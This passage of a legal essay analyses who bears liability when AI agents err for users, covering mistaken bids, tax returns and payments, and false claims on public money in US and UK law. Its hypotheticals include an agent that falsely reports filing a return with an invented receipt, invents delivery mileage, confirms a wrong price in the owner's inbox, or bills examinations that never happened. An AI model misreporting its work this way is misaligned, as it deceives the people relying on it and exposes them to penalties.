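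The answer would be less certain if the agent had bid low because it misread the cost of ingredients, rather than because it misplaced the decimal point. The agent would have offered the price it had calculated, and the error would lie in the reasons for the bid. After *Statoil*, the café owner might have to honour the bid even if the council had guessed what went wrong.

English law is unsettled if no officer looked at the bids. A bidder whose software made the mistake might well lose on the majority's reasoning in Quoine, but would almost certainly win on Lord Mance's. Neither binds an English court.

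Public purchasing rules can help because they require officials to check bids for mistakes. Under the traditional US federal rules for sealed bids (section 14.407 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation), an official who suspects a mistake must ask the bidder to confirm the price. The official may correct clerical errors, such as an obviously misplaced decimal point, before awarding the contract. The US government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025, so bidders should check the current wording and section number. The regulation covers federal agencies, while states and cities have their own rules.

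Suppose a federal agency had received the same bids in dollars. If it found the mistake before the award, it could check with the café owner and correct her price to $6.40, and she would lose to the bidder at $5.90. If the mistake was found after the award, she would need clear and convincing evidence of it, and it would have to be so obvious that the official should have suspected it. Her instructions to the agent and the other bids would probably be enough. The agency still could not raise her price to $6.40, because a corrected price may not exceed the next lowest acceptable bid. It could cancel the contract, in which case she would avoid the loss but give up the work.

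European Union law treats the same bid as an abnormally low tender. Article 69 of the 2014 public procurement directive requires a purchasing body to ask for an explanation when a price looks abnormally low for the work. The body may reject the bid if the explanation doesn't adequately account for the price. The rule is aimed at suppliers who can't deliver what they promise or who break labour law to keep costs down, but asking for an explanation would also reveal a typing error. The café owner could not explain how to make lunch for 64p, so the council could reject her bid. The EU's Court of Justice has also allowed bidders to correct obvious errors, provided the correction doesn't amount to a new bid.

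Her contract would be far too small for the directive to apply, and it is also too small for the similar rule in Britain's Procurement Act 2023. That rule lets a public body disregard an abnormally low bid after giving the supplier a chance to show that it can do the work at that price. A council could still sensibly put the same check into its own bidding terms, because a supplier that can't afford to cook the lunches is likely to stop supplying them.

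All these checks work only if the question reaches a person. If the council emails the café owner to confirm £0.64 and her agent has access to her inbox, the agent may reply that the price is correct. The council would then have good reason to believe that she meant it, and she would lose her best argument. To get a useful answer, the council should telephone her, or at least ask for confirmation from a named person. She should object as soon as she learns of the error and before she serves any lunches, because carrying on at that price would look like agreement.

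## Who answers for a wrong or missing tax return or payment?

The café owner owes tax on what she earned, whatever errors her agent makes. The law of mistake may release her from selling lunches at 64p, but no similar rule releases her from tax. In variant A, she still owes the tax on the missing £1,000, plus interest for paying it late.

Penalties depend largely on how careful the taxpayer was. An American taxpayer can escape many of them by proving "reasonable cause", which usually means that she took ordinary care and still failed to comply. British tribunals ask whether the taxpayer took reasonable care over an incorrect return, or had a reasonable excuse for a late one. The two countries differ most in how they treat taxpayers who left the filing to someone else.

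### Returns that nobody filed

Robert Boyle was executor of his mother's estate and hired a lawyer to deal with it. Boyle and his wife asked the lawyer several times in 1979 about the estate's tax return, and he assured them he would file it in plenty of time. But his office had left the deadline off its calendar, and the return went in three months late. The IRS charged a penalty of $17,124.45.

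In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the late-filing penalty. The court accepted that hiring a lawyer was prudent, but held that relying on an agent to file is not reasonable cause for missing a deadline, because it takes no special training to find out the deadline and make sure it is met. A taxpayer may be excused, however, if an accountant wrongly advises her that she needn't file at all, since most people can't spot an error in advice on tax law.

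The court also allowed that events beyond the taxpayer's control, such as illness or postal delays, could excuse a missed deadline. Four justices added that there was a strong argument for excusing people who are physically or mentally unable to keep track of one. Someone who uses an AI agent because of such a disability might therefore have a defence, but it would rest on the disability rather than on trust in the agent.

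Each year from 2014 to 2016, an accountant prepared the tax return of Wayne Lee, a Florida surgeon, and Lee reviewed it and signed Form 8879 to authorise electronic filing. The accountant never sent any of the returns. According to Lee, the firm's software couldn't handle returns that complicated, and the accountant didn't tell him. The IRS had the wrong address for Lee, so he learned of the problem only when an IRS agent visited his office in December 2018.

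Lee had overpaid his tax every year and asked the IRS to put the surplus towards the next year's bill. But a taxpayer can generally claim credit only for payments made in the three and a half years before he files. By the time Lee filed for 2014, his payments for that year were too old, and he lost a $288,409 credit. That left him with unpaid tax for 2015 and 2016, and more than $70,000 in penalties.

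The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit applied Boyle and refused to excuse him. In its opinion, which appears in Tax Notes' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Boyle Rule Applies to E-Filed Returns* (2023), the court explained that signing Form 8879 only authorises filing. An electronic return does not count as filed until the IRS acknowledges accepting it, and Lee had never asked either the IRS or his accountant whether that had happened. Judge Barbara Lagoa agreed with the result but warned that taxpayers probably don't understand this risk. She thought it unclear whether Lee would have escaped the penalties even if his accountant had lied to him about filing.

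A taxpayer who used software instead of an accountant would probably do no better. The court in Lee's case cited a 2020 decision, *All Stacked Up Masonry*, in which another federal court held that relying on tax software did not excuse late filing. Arguing that an AI agent is only a tool wouldn't help either, because the failure to file would then be the taxpayer's own.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, has proposed relaxing the rule for electronic returns. Federal Tax Procedure (2023), a blog for practitioners, makes a point that supports the proposal. Taxpayers who sign a paper return can mail it themselves, by a method that guarantees it will count as filed on time, but they give up that control when an accountant files electronically for them.

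The rule in Boyle was harsh on Lee, but it suits AI agents fairly well. A taxpayer can usually find out from the tax authority whether her return has arrived, which takes much less effort than checking the return for errors.

### Returns with the wrong figures

When a return arrives on time but contains errors, the usual American penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax. Taxpayers have often tried to avoid it by blaming their software, an argument known as the TurboTax defence after a popular tax program.

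Blaming tax software failed as a defense in the U.S. Tax Court's *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000). Bunney had left out a gain of $64,054 on his home and deducted the $11,000 cost of a horse, among other errors. He argued that the tax form was complicated and that he had used a program to fill it in. The court answered that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it", and held him liable for the penalty on the errors he had admitted. He had also wrongly claimed that his former wife owed the tax on half of the money he withdrew from his retirement accounts, but the court excused him from the penalty on that half because the law had been unclear.

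Kurt Olsen succeeded eleven years later. His wife received income from a trust, which came with a tax form the couple had never seen. Olsen bought a more sophisticated version of his tax program to deal with it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake that kept the amount of income off the return. He then reviewed the return and ran the program's checks, which missed the error. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court cancelled a penalty of $1,859 because the mistake was an isolated slip and Olsen had made a real effort to get his tax right. The decision is not a precedent for other cases.

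Tax Notes' *Omitted Income, Accuracy-Related Penalties and Reasonable Cause* (2013) describes a similar case, *Andersen*, in which taxpayers left out about $28,000 of wages. The court excused them because the mistake was isolated and they had a history of compliance.

The Busches made a more visible error, which anyone glancing at their return would have seen. They had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, but their program didn't accept cents and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest*. They told the court that honest mistakes happen, and the judge agreed that in general they do. But Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense* reports that their defence suffered because they hadn't reviewed the return.

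Scholars disagree about whether the defence should be wider. Mock and Shurtz argue in *The TurboTax Defense* that the courts have missed a chance to explain when the defence is justified, and they want the US Treasury to issue detailed rules. Marr takes the opposite view in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* and considers Olsen wrongly decided. Olsen's result seems right, because a penalty meant to encourage care achieves little against someone who was already careful. But clear rules would be more useful than a few decisions that nobody can rely on.

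### Dealers Auto Auction

The most useful decision for users of AI agents concerns Dealers Auto Auction, a car auction business in Phoenix. The firm had to send the IRS a Form 8300 whenever a customer paid more than $10,000 in cash, at once or in related instalments. After the IRS proposed $21,200 in penalties for failures in 2014, the firm bought a program called AuctionMaster to track cash payments and prepare the forms. It filed 116 forms for 2016, but the IRS found that it should have filed at least 266 more and charged it $118,140 in penalties, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures*.

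The IRS relied on Boyle, but the Tax Court held in April 2025 that Boyle did not rule out the firm's defence. The firm claimed that the software had failed to alert it that forms were due, not that it had delegated its filing duty to the software. That is closer to receiving bad advice about whether to file. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* explains that a malfunction could therefore be reasonable cause if the firm had used the software correctly. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) says the court rejected the IRS's "blanket assertion" to the contrary. The IRS also accepts in its own manual that some hardware and software failures are beyond a taxpayer's control.

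The firm lost because it couldn't prove a malfunction. It argued only that there "may have been" a computer failure. It claimed that AuctionMaster filed the forms by itself, although the manual described only printing them. It had no evidence that its staff had entered the payments correctly. The software company's June 2017 improvements to the Form 8300 features didn't prove that the earlier version was broken.

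The court also found that the firm would have lost even if it had proved a malfunction, because it had not acted responsibly. The firm gave no evidence about how it had installed the software or trained its staff. It said it had trusted the program because some forms were coming out. But it had needed at least 212 forms in 2014, and the court thought a drop to 116 should have alerted the firm to a problem.

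That comparison may be weaker than it looks. The 2014 penalties covered 121 forms the firm had not filed and 91 statements it had not given to customers, which add up to exactly 212. If the court got its figure from that sum, it may have counted some sales twice, and the real drop may have been much smaller. Still, the firm did not offer its own explanation for the number.

The accountant Hamilton (2025), who also discusses this case in his blog page *A Surprise Tax From Life Insurance Loans*, calls it abusive to penalise a firm that tried to comply as heavily as one that didn't care. He has a point about the size of the penalty, but a firm that has already been in trouble over the same form has good reason to count its forms.

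### How much checking is enough?

The Tax Court expected Dealers Auto to understand what its software did, feed it correct information, notice an implausible result and have evidence of all this. It did not expect the firm to prove that every entry was right. The same standard would let the user of an AI agent leave the individual steps to the agent, provided that she checks the outcome against something she knows independently and does not just ask the agent whether its work is correct.

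An AI agent changes the argument in Bunney's case, where he was responsible for his figures because he typed them in himself. In variant A, the café owner's records correctly show takings of £7,200, but the agent misread them. She could prove that she supplied the right information and that the output was wrong, which Dealers Auto could not do. Showing why the agent went wrong may be harder, since a language model can misread a record without any faulty line of code. She should keep the original records and the agent's log, because running the agent again may not reproduce the error.

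Her difficulty is that she checked nothing. The kind of rough comparison the court had in mind would not have caught this error, because £6,200 looks normal beside her quarterly average of £7,000. She would have had to compare the total with her own books to find it.

The Tax Court has said that software is not professional advice, although it has suggested that relying on a program might be reasonable if the program contained an error. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) warned that chatbots might not answer complex tax questions accurately. The law firm Wood LLP reports the Service's view that relying on AI advice is unlikely to count as reasonable if no tax professional has vetted it. AI has improved greatly since 2024, so inaccuracy is now a weaker reason for this position. A better reason to trust an accountant more than an agent is that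 the accountant has qualifications and professional duties, and can explain afterwards what the client told him.

An agent's mistakes in advice and in copying also deserve different treatment. Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* draws on Boyle to argue that checking a legal citation is a routine task rather than a matter of judgment, so a person who leaves it entirely to AI has not taken ordinary care. By the same reasoning, a user would be easier to excuse if her agent misunderstood a difficult tax relief than if it miscopied a number she could have checked.

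A taxpayer might instead hire an accountant who uses AI. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Issues Guidelines on AI Use* reports that in June 2026 the IRS office that regulates tax practitioners told them they remain fully responsible for the accuracy of work they do with AI. That should make it easier for clients to rely on them, but Gray Reed notes that no court has settled the point.

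No reported British or American decision yet seems to involve a taxpayer who relied on AI to prepare a return. Soled and Galler's *Tax Advice and AI* discusses how Congress, the IRS and the courts should respond to such taxpayers. The AI cases that tax courts have decided mostly concern invented authorities in legal arguments. In Britain, Felicity Harber cited fictitious cases when she appealed against a penalty for not telling HMRC about a taxable property sale, as described in Cattell's *AI at the tax tribunal* (2026). The US Tax Court dealt with invented citations in *Clinco*, the subject of the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*. Those cases show that judges expect people to check what AI gives them, but not when an error in a return counts as careless.

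### Reasonable care in Britain

British tribunals judge a taxpayer against a responsible person in the same position, with the same experience. This test comes from a 1991 VAT case, *Clean Car Company*, which Tax Journal's *Krason careless conduct* quotes in discussing a 2026 decision about a Mr Krason. HMRC had accused him of deliberately paying too little tax and, when that failed, of carelessness. The tribunal rejected every reason HMRC gave, so a wrong return does not prove carelessness.

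Simmons & Simmons' *Tax penalties for “carelessness” and “deliberate inaccuracy”* describes a case in which the directors of a company called Delphi did nothing after being warned about a tax scheme and advised to get an independent opinion. The tribunal considered this careless but cancelled the penalty, because the errors in the returns came from a reasonable view of the law at the time, not from the directors' inaction. This reasoning could help someone whose agent made a mistake that no sensible check would have found.

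The penalty for a careless error is between nothing and 30% of the tax at stake, depending partly on whether the taxpayer told HMRC before HMRC asked. ICAEW's *Suspension of penalties for a one-off tax error* explains that HMRC can suspend the penalty for up to two years if this would help the taxpayer avoid another penalty. Suspension is difficult to apply to one-off errors, but it could work well for errors made by AI agents. HMRC could, for example, require the taxpayer to read and approve each return before her software files it, as a condition of the suspension.

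In variant A, the café owner was probably careless. A prudent trader would have compared the takings on her annual return with her own books and found £1,000 missing. If she pays basic-rate tax and her profits are high enough for National Insurance at 6%, she owes about £260 more. The maximum penalty would be £78, and HMRC could reduce it to nothing if she reported the error unprompted. She should report it as soon as she finds it, because under the Finance Act 2007 even an innocent error counts as careless if the taxpayer later discovers it and doesn't take reasonable steps to tell HMRC.

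British law is more flexible than Boyle about late returns, because relying on another person can be a reasonable excuse, but only if the taxpayer took reasonable care to avoid the failure. Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC* describes how the Upper Tribunal applied the same condition to people who hadn't supplied information HMRC had demanded. They lost on this point partly because they never questioned their adviser despite repeated warnings from HMRC.

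In variant B, the café owner's best argument is that the agent falsely reported filing the return. This would probably count for more in Britain than in the United States. An AI agent is not a "person" she relied on, but a tribunal could reach much the same result by asking what a responsible trader would have done. She knew it was the last evening for filing, and she could have asked for HMRC's confirmation or checked her tax account the next morning. A tribunal might excuse a first failure, especially if the agent had filed reliably before and showed her a convincing but invented receipt, but it would be much less likely to excuse her if this happened again.

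She must file promptly once HMRC's letter arrives, because an excuse doesn't last indefinitely. If she loses, she will normally get a penalty point rather than an immediate fine. If she also failed to pay on time, she would face separate interest and penalties. Any claim she has against the agent's maker wouldn't change what she owes HMRC, just as Lee's settlement with his accountant didn't reduce his debt to the IRS.

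### Payments that go astray

A small error that delays a payment can also be expensive, even when the return is right. In April 2008 a company called First American was sending about $60 million in property tax to a California county for Bank of America and others. A formatting error hid one line of its spreadsheet, so it missed a payment of $6,309,406 for the bank. It wired the money the morning after the deadline. The California Court of Appeal (2011) records that the county charged a penalty of $594,942 and secured it on 123 properties owned by the bank's borrowers. According to Midpage's *First American Commercial Real Estate*, the county could cancel a penalty for circumstances beyond the taxpayer's control, but the court held that a clerical error by the taxpayer's own agent did not qualify.

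A user whose AI agent pays the wrong account would be in a similar position and would want the money back from her bank. Suppose the café owner tells her agent to pay HMRC £2,400. The agent might enter the wrong account number and pay a stranger, or it might pay twice because it received no confirmation the first time. In both the US and the UK, the bank's duty to refund her depends mainly on whether the payment was "unauthorised".

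The main American rule for consumers' accounts is Regulation E. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer started the transfer herself. If a court treated the agent as another person, she would usually still lose, because the definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she had told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. The official commentary applies this exclusion even where the person exceeds the consumer's instructions. So neither the wrong payment nor the duplicate would normally be unauthorised.

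Regulation E also requires banks to correct their own errors. If the agent sent one instruction and the bank paid it twice, the consumer could get the second payment back. If the agent sent two instructions, the bank made no error.

A café's business account would fall outside Regulation E. Many American business transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is more helpful. Its rule on agreed security procedures works much like the one in section 10 of UETA. A customer who followed the procedure may not have to pay for a duplicate transfer, or one to the wrong recipient, if the bank would have caught the error by following it too.

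In Britain, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 protect very small businesses as well as consumers. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. If the café owner approved the £2,400 in her banking app, she authorised it, even if she didn't notice the wrong account number. If she had given the agent standing permission to make payments, her private instruction to pay only once probably wouldn't matter. A limit set with the bank would be far more useful, because she wouldn't have consented to a payment above it.

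She would have a better case if the agent had got into her bank account without her permission. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and its record that someone used her security details is not necessarily enough to prove that she consented. But she can lose the refund if she was grossly negligent with those details, for example by leaving her banking password in a file she let the agent read.

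Under a separate rule in the British regulations, a bank that pays the account number it received has carried out the payment correctly, even if the account belongs to someone other than the named payee. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If it can't, the café owner can ask it in writing for the information she needs to claim the money from the recipient, who generally has no right to keep a mistaken payment. Her tax remains unpaid until HMRC receives the £2,400.

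A duplicate payment to HMRC is less serious, because she can ask for it back or leave it as credit towards a later bill.

British banks also refund many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but those rules don't cover ordinary mistakes. It is unclear whether they would help if the agent paid a false invoice that the café owner never saw. Many banks now check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn the customer if it doesn't. That check would probably catch a payment meant for HMRC but addressed to a stranger, if the agent stops and shows her the warning.

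## Who answers for a false claim on public money?

If an AI agent makes a false claim for a grant, a benefit or a medical fee, the state pays out too much, and it has different ways to recover that money than it has for underpaid tax. The harshest is the US False Claims Act, under which a defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. But the Act requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, and an agent can send a false claim that nobody has read.

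### What the government must prove

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop contractors from cheating the government during the Civil War. The government can sue under it, and so can a private whistleblower, who sues in the government's name and receives a share of any money recovered.

The defendant must have made a claim or caused someone else to make one. A claim is a request for federal money, including one sent to a state agency or contractor that is spending the money on a federal programme. According to OpenJurist, the definition excludes "an income subsidy with no restrictions" on how an individual uses it. This exclusion clearly protects a shop that overcharges a pensioner, because the pension is hers to spend. It is less clear whether it protects a pensioner who lies to get the pension.

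The claim must also be false, as when a doctor bills for ten tests but did five. A broken promise is usually not enough. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a ruling that Detroit's promises to follow federal transport rules could not support a fraud claim, because they concerned the future. A firm that promised to have a person review its agent's claims, and later stopped, would probably not be liable for the broken promise alone. It would more likely be liable if it certified that the reviews had taken place when they had not.

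The falsehood must be material, meaning it could influence whether the government pays. Invented mileage on a travel claim is material, while a wrong middle initial probably isn't.

Finally, the defendant must have acted "knowingly", which can mean any of three things:

- Actual knowledge: the defendant was aware that the claim was false.
- Deliberate ignorance: the defendant was aware of a substantial risk that it was false and intentionally avoided checking.
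- Reckless disregard: the defendant was conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it was false and submitted it anyway.

Nobody has to prove that the defendant specifically intended to defraud the government.

The Act excludes claims and statements made under the federal tax code, so an American who sent the IRS the invented mileage log from variant C would not face triple damages under it. Gibson Dunn reports that in 2026 a federal appeals court applied the exclusion to a claim that an employer had withheld too little payroll tax. State laws can differ, and a bill introduced in Minnesota in April 2026 would extend that state's version of the Act to tax claims against larger taxpayers.

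### What did the defendant believe?

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, often pay pharmacies no more than their "usual and customary" price for a drug. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, whistleblowers accused the companies SuperValu and Safeway of reporting full retail prices while giving many customers discounts. They said Safeway charged $10 for a 90-day supply in 94% of its cash sales of one cholesterol drug, but reported prices as high as $108.

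The companies replied that "usual and customary" was ambiguous. A lower court had ruled for them because a reasonable person could have taken the phrase to mean the retail price, even if the companies themselves had not. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Courts must look at what the defendant knew and believed when submitting the claim, so an excuse that a lawyer thinks of afterwards doesn't help.

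The court gave the example of a driver who passes a sign saying "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but if a police officer had told him that morning that anything over 50 mph was unreasonable, he can hardly defend driving at 80 by arguing that someone else might have misunderstood the sign.

Four days after the ruling, the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) cited it against the insurer Cigna, which had argued that the rules on its diagnosis data were ambiguous. A drug manufacturer lost a similar argument in 2026. It had written to the regulator asking it to change a pricing rule, and the regulator had refused. The appeals court thought the letter helped show that the company knew its reading was probably wrong.

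### What if nobody believed anything?

Executives at these companies thought about prices and wrote emails about them. Suppose instead that an American clinic lets an AI agent read its patient notes and write and send its Medicare bills. One bill is for an examination that never happened. Nobody at the clinic has seen the bill, so nobody there has a belief about whether it is true.

If a human billing clerk had invented the examination, a court might well attribute the clerk's knowledge to the clinic. A tool has no knowledge to attribute, so a law against fraud could, strangely, let a clinic reduce its legal exposure by replacing clerks with software.

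The Supreme Court's opinion contains a possible answer in a rule it quotes from the general law of fraud. Under that rule, it can be enough that a person asserts something as a fact while "conscious that he has neither knowledge nor belief" in it. A manager who knows that nobody reads the bills, and lets the agent certify them as accurate, arguably does this.

The manager's best reply is that she did hold a belief about the software as a whole. If the clinic had tested the agent on 500 old bills and found fewer mistakes than its clerks made, she could honestly believe that each new bill was probably right. Employers trust competent clerks in the same way. This reply is convincing if someone ran the test and kept checking the agent's work, but much less so if the clinic relied only on a sales brochure.

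### Is it reckless not to monitor an agent?

Several lawyers think it can be. Price Benowitz's *False Claims Act* describes the Act's definition of knowledge as a duty to make "at least limited inquiries" into the accuracy of claims. Graves, in *Navigating the False Claims Act in the Age of AI*, argues that people still need to verify and audit billing done by AI, partly because a model can learn which billing codes bring in more money and start to suggest them more often. Graves also worries that staff who leave the work to AI will lose the skill to check it.

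There is also an argument from fairness, since whoever switches on the software decides how much to check and gets the money if it claims too much. McGuireWoods, a law firm, similarly describes automation as moving decisions rather than removing them.

The main objection is that this turns carelessness into fraud. In Arnold & Porter's *Is There FCA “Objective Recklessness”?* (2024), a defence lawyer notes that "should have known" and "should have asked" are the language of negligence. In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether a defendant can be liable for failing to notice a risk so obvious that anyone should have noticed it. The lawyer asked a Justice Department official about this at a conference and got the answer "it depends".

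In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor expect companies to argue that they could not have known about a false output because it emerged from the model and no person had put it there. They write mainly about firms that sell AI to the government, but a clinic could make the same argument about its bills.

The objection seems right for a firm that tested its agent, sampled its claims and missed a rare error. Even Price Benowitz accepts that someone who checks diligently but accidentally uses a wrong Medicare code has not broken the Act. The objection is weaker for a firm that never checked. Anyone who runs such software in 2026 has probably heard that AI can make things up, although knowing that in general is less than knowing of a substantial risk in one's own system.

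Liability for a false claim would usually depend on whether the claimant had been warned. In May 2026 a wireless company agreed to pay more than $17 million over subsidies for broadband customers who did not qualify. The government alleged that the company had failed to screen, train or supervise its human sales agents. It also alleged that the company's own employees had told the agents to submit inaccurate information, and the regulator's inspector general said that executives took no corrective action after a warning. The case therefore doesn't establish that poor supervision alone is enough for liability.

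### AI in medical billing

Courts are most likely to decide these points in medical billing cases, because providers send the government a great many claims and already use AI to write them. Some sellers of this software advertise that insurers accept more than 98% of its claims without correction. McGuireWoods points out that this figure measures only whether the insurer paid. A well-formatted claim for an examination that never took place would count as a success.

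The same firm expects lawsuits to focus on the software's records. A billing system may log its confidence in each code, the warnings it raised and the staff member who overrode them. If an administrator switched off a warning to get bills out faster, the log may be the best evidence of recklessness. Whistleblowers are often insiders who can see these records. The logs can also protect a provider that reads them and corrects the errors.

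Software sales contracts may also hurt the provider. Many state that the customer alone is responsible for complying with the law and that the seller doesn't promise error-free software. The government could use such a clause to argue that the provider knew about the software's limits before sending its first claim.

O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) predicts that the government will pursue cases where doctors accepted AI output without properly reviewing it. It quotes a federal health inspector's guidance from February 2026, which lists AI-generated prompts to doctors among potentially abusive practices. The firm also warns that an AI company could be liable for causing its customers' false claims, even if it has no contract with the government. The company must still have acted knowingly, which is easier to prove if it designed the product to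 increase bills.

The government made this kind of accusation against Vohra, a large American provider of wound care in nursing homes. Its doctors removed dead tissue from patients' wounds, sometimes by surgery and sometimes by simpler methods. The Department of Justice's *United States Files False Claims Act Complaint Against Vohra Wound Physicians* alleges that the company programmed its record software to bill the work as surgery even when it wasn't. Rose (2025) adds that the software put pre-programmed text into medical records without input from the treating doctor.

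In November 2025, Vohra and its owner agreed to pay $45 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*. The settlement did not determine liability. An independent organisation must now review the company's claims and software. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and HHS Cracking Down on Alleged Wound Care Fraud* (2026) notes that the government brought the case without a whistleblower.

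Lawyers cite Vohra as a warning about AI. If the allegations were true, people at the company chose the false output in advance, so their knowledge would be easy to establish. The case leaves open how to establish knowledge when an AI agent invents an examination without anyone having chosen that output.

A settlement with the insurer Aetna may be a better warning for users of agents. Aetna agreed in March 2026 to pay $117.7 million. The government alleged that Aetna had searched medical records for extra diagnoses that would bring in more money, but had not withdrawn earlier diagnoses that the same search showed were unsupported. A firm would create the same imbalance if it told an agent to find every payment the firm could claim but gave no instruction to look for overpayments.

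### How automation multiplies the penalty

An AI agent with a bad rule can repeat a false claim a thousand times. The penalty is now between $14,308 and $28,619 per claim, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026). These are the 2025 amounts. The government normally raises them every year, but Vought (2026) told federal agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that a shutdown had prevented it from collecting the price data it needed.

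Suppose a clinic's agent inflates 1,000 bills by $50 each and a court finds that the clinic acted recklessly. The table compares this with a single bill inflated by $50,000.

| | One bill inflated by $50,000 | 1,000 bills inflated by $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Triple damages | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Penalties | $14,308 to $28,619 | $14,308,000 to $28,619,000 |
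| Total owed | $164,308 to $178,619 | $14,458,000 to $28,769,000 |

The loss is the same, but the clinic with 1,000 small errors owes at least 80 times as much. A defendant can argue that such a sum breaches the constitutional ban on excessive fines, and a court might reduce it. The amounts can still be huge. In 2025 a jury found the pharmacy company Omnicare and its parent, CVS Health, liable for more than $135 million in damages. According to Steptoe, the judge tripled the damages and limited the penalties to $542 million, for a total of nearly $950 million.

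Repeated errors are also easier to find. The Justice Department says that people who search public data for signs of fraud have filed more than 45% of whistleblower complaints since the 2024 financial year. An agent that adds $50 to every bill leaves the kind of pattern they look for.

For smaller sums, a federal agency can use the Administrative False Claims Act if the Justice Department decides not to sue. The agency brings the case before an administrative judge or a member of a contract appeals board. Congress renamed this older procedure in December 2024 and raised the limit on disputed claims from $150,000 to $1 million. The Department of Homeland Security's *Implementation of the Administrative False Claims Act* (2025) explains that the agency can demand up to double the amount falsely claimed, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can't bring these cases. The agency normally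 has six years to act, but may have up to ten if it learns of the violation late.

These cases have a maximum penalty but no minimum. The General Services Administration (2024), which manages federal property and purchasing, set its maximum at $13,700. An agency with the same maximum could therefore demand up to $13.8 million in the clinic's case, but it could also choose an amount much closer to the $50,000 loss. This flexibility makes the law better suited to an agent's small, repeated mistakes, although the agency must still prove knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness.

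### Benefits paid by mistake

Benefits law often lets the government recover overpayments from claimants who did nothing wrong. In Britain, section 71ZB of the Social Security Administration Act 1992 allows it to recover any overpayment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Officials can choose not to recover the money, but a claimant has no right to keep it just because she was careful. To recover overpayments of many older benefits, the government must show that the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose something, though even an innocent misrepresentation is enough.

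American Social Security rules are more lenient. The agency must waive recovery of an overpayment if the claimant was not at fault and repayment would either leave her short of money for ordinary living expenses or be unfair. She is at fault if she made a statement she knew or should have known was incorrect, or accepted a payment she could have been expected to know was wrong. Officials must consider her age and any physical, mental, educational or language difficulties. Someone who used an agent because she couldn't manage the form alone would therefore have a better case than someone who didn't want to read it.

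The British rule avoids an argument over whether the claimant should have checked her agent's work. Its drawback is that a person on a low income may have spent the money long before anyone finds the mistake.

Punishment in Britain does depend on her state of mind. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by false representation if she dishonestly makes a statement that she knows is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intends to gain or to cause a loss. A statement made to a machine counts. To decide whether she was dishonest, a court first establishes what she actually knew or believed, then judges her conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. Failing to read a claim is careless, but she would probably be dishonest if she chose an agent because it invents expenses and then deliberately avoided checking its claims.

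A public body could also sue for deceit, a civil wrong. Under *Derry v Peek*, an 1889 English case that the US Supreme Court quoted in the SuperValu case, it would have to show that she lacked an honest belief in the statement. The same problem arises if nobody read the claim.

### The invented mileage as a benefit or grant claim

Suppose the café owner receives Universal Credit, and each month her agent reports her takings and expenses. Over a year it invents 4,000 miles of deliveries, as in variant C. If each mile counts as 45p of expenses, her reported income is £1,800 too low. Universal Credit normally falls by 55p for each extra £1 of earnings, so she may have received £990 too much.

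She will probably have to repay the £990, even though she didn't know about the log. If officials decide she was negligent and didn't take reasonable steps to correct the error, they can add a civil penalty of £50. She hasn't committed fraud unless she was dishonest. But if she reads the log, realises what has happened and keeps quiet so that the payments continue, she risks prosecution.

False claims on a grant could cost her far more in the United States. If she ran her café there, a federal grant might pay her 70 cents a mile to deliver meals to elderly people. If the agent spread the 4,000 invented miles over 12 monthly claims, she would receive $2,800 that she wasn't owed. The claims would be false, and the miles would clearly be material because the grant pays by the mile. If she acted knowingly throughout, she would owe between $180,096 and $351,828 under the False Claims Act. A single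 annual claim for the same miles would cost her as little as $22,708.

She probably isn't liable for the first month. She was careless to tell the agent to claim whatever it could and not check what it claimed, but she had no particular reason to think it would invent journeys. She would be in a worse position if she knew the agent would tick a box stating that she had personally reviewed the claim, because she would know that statement was false whatever she believed about the mileage.

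Each later month is harder to excuse, because once she sees a payment for deliveries she never made, she either knows about the problem or is choosing not to ask. She can't safely keep the earlier money either, because the Act also covers people who knowingly avoid repaying the government. In May 2026 an American operator of psychiatric hospitals, its founder and two executives agreed to pay $32 million over allegations that it kept Medicare payments its own consultants had identified as overpayments. She should stop the agent, tell the agency that runs the grant and repay the $2,800. A court may reduce triple damages to double if she cooperates fully and reports everything within 30 days of finding out, before any case has begun and before she knows of an investigation.

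## When is the public body responsible for its own system's errors?

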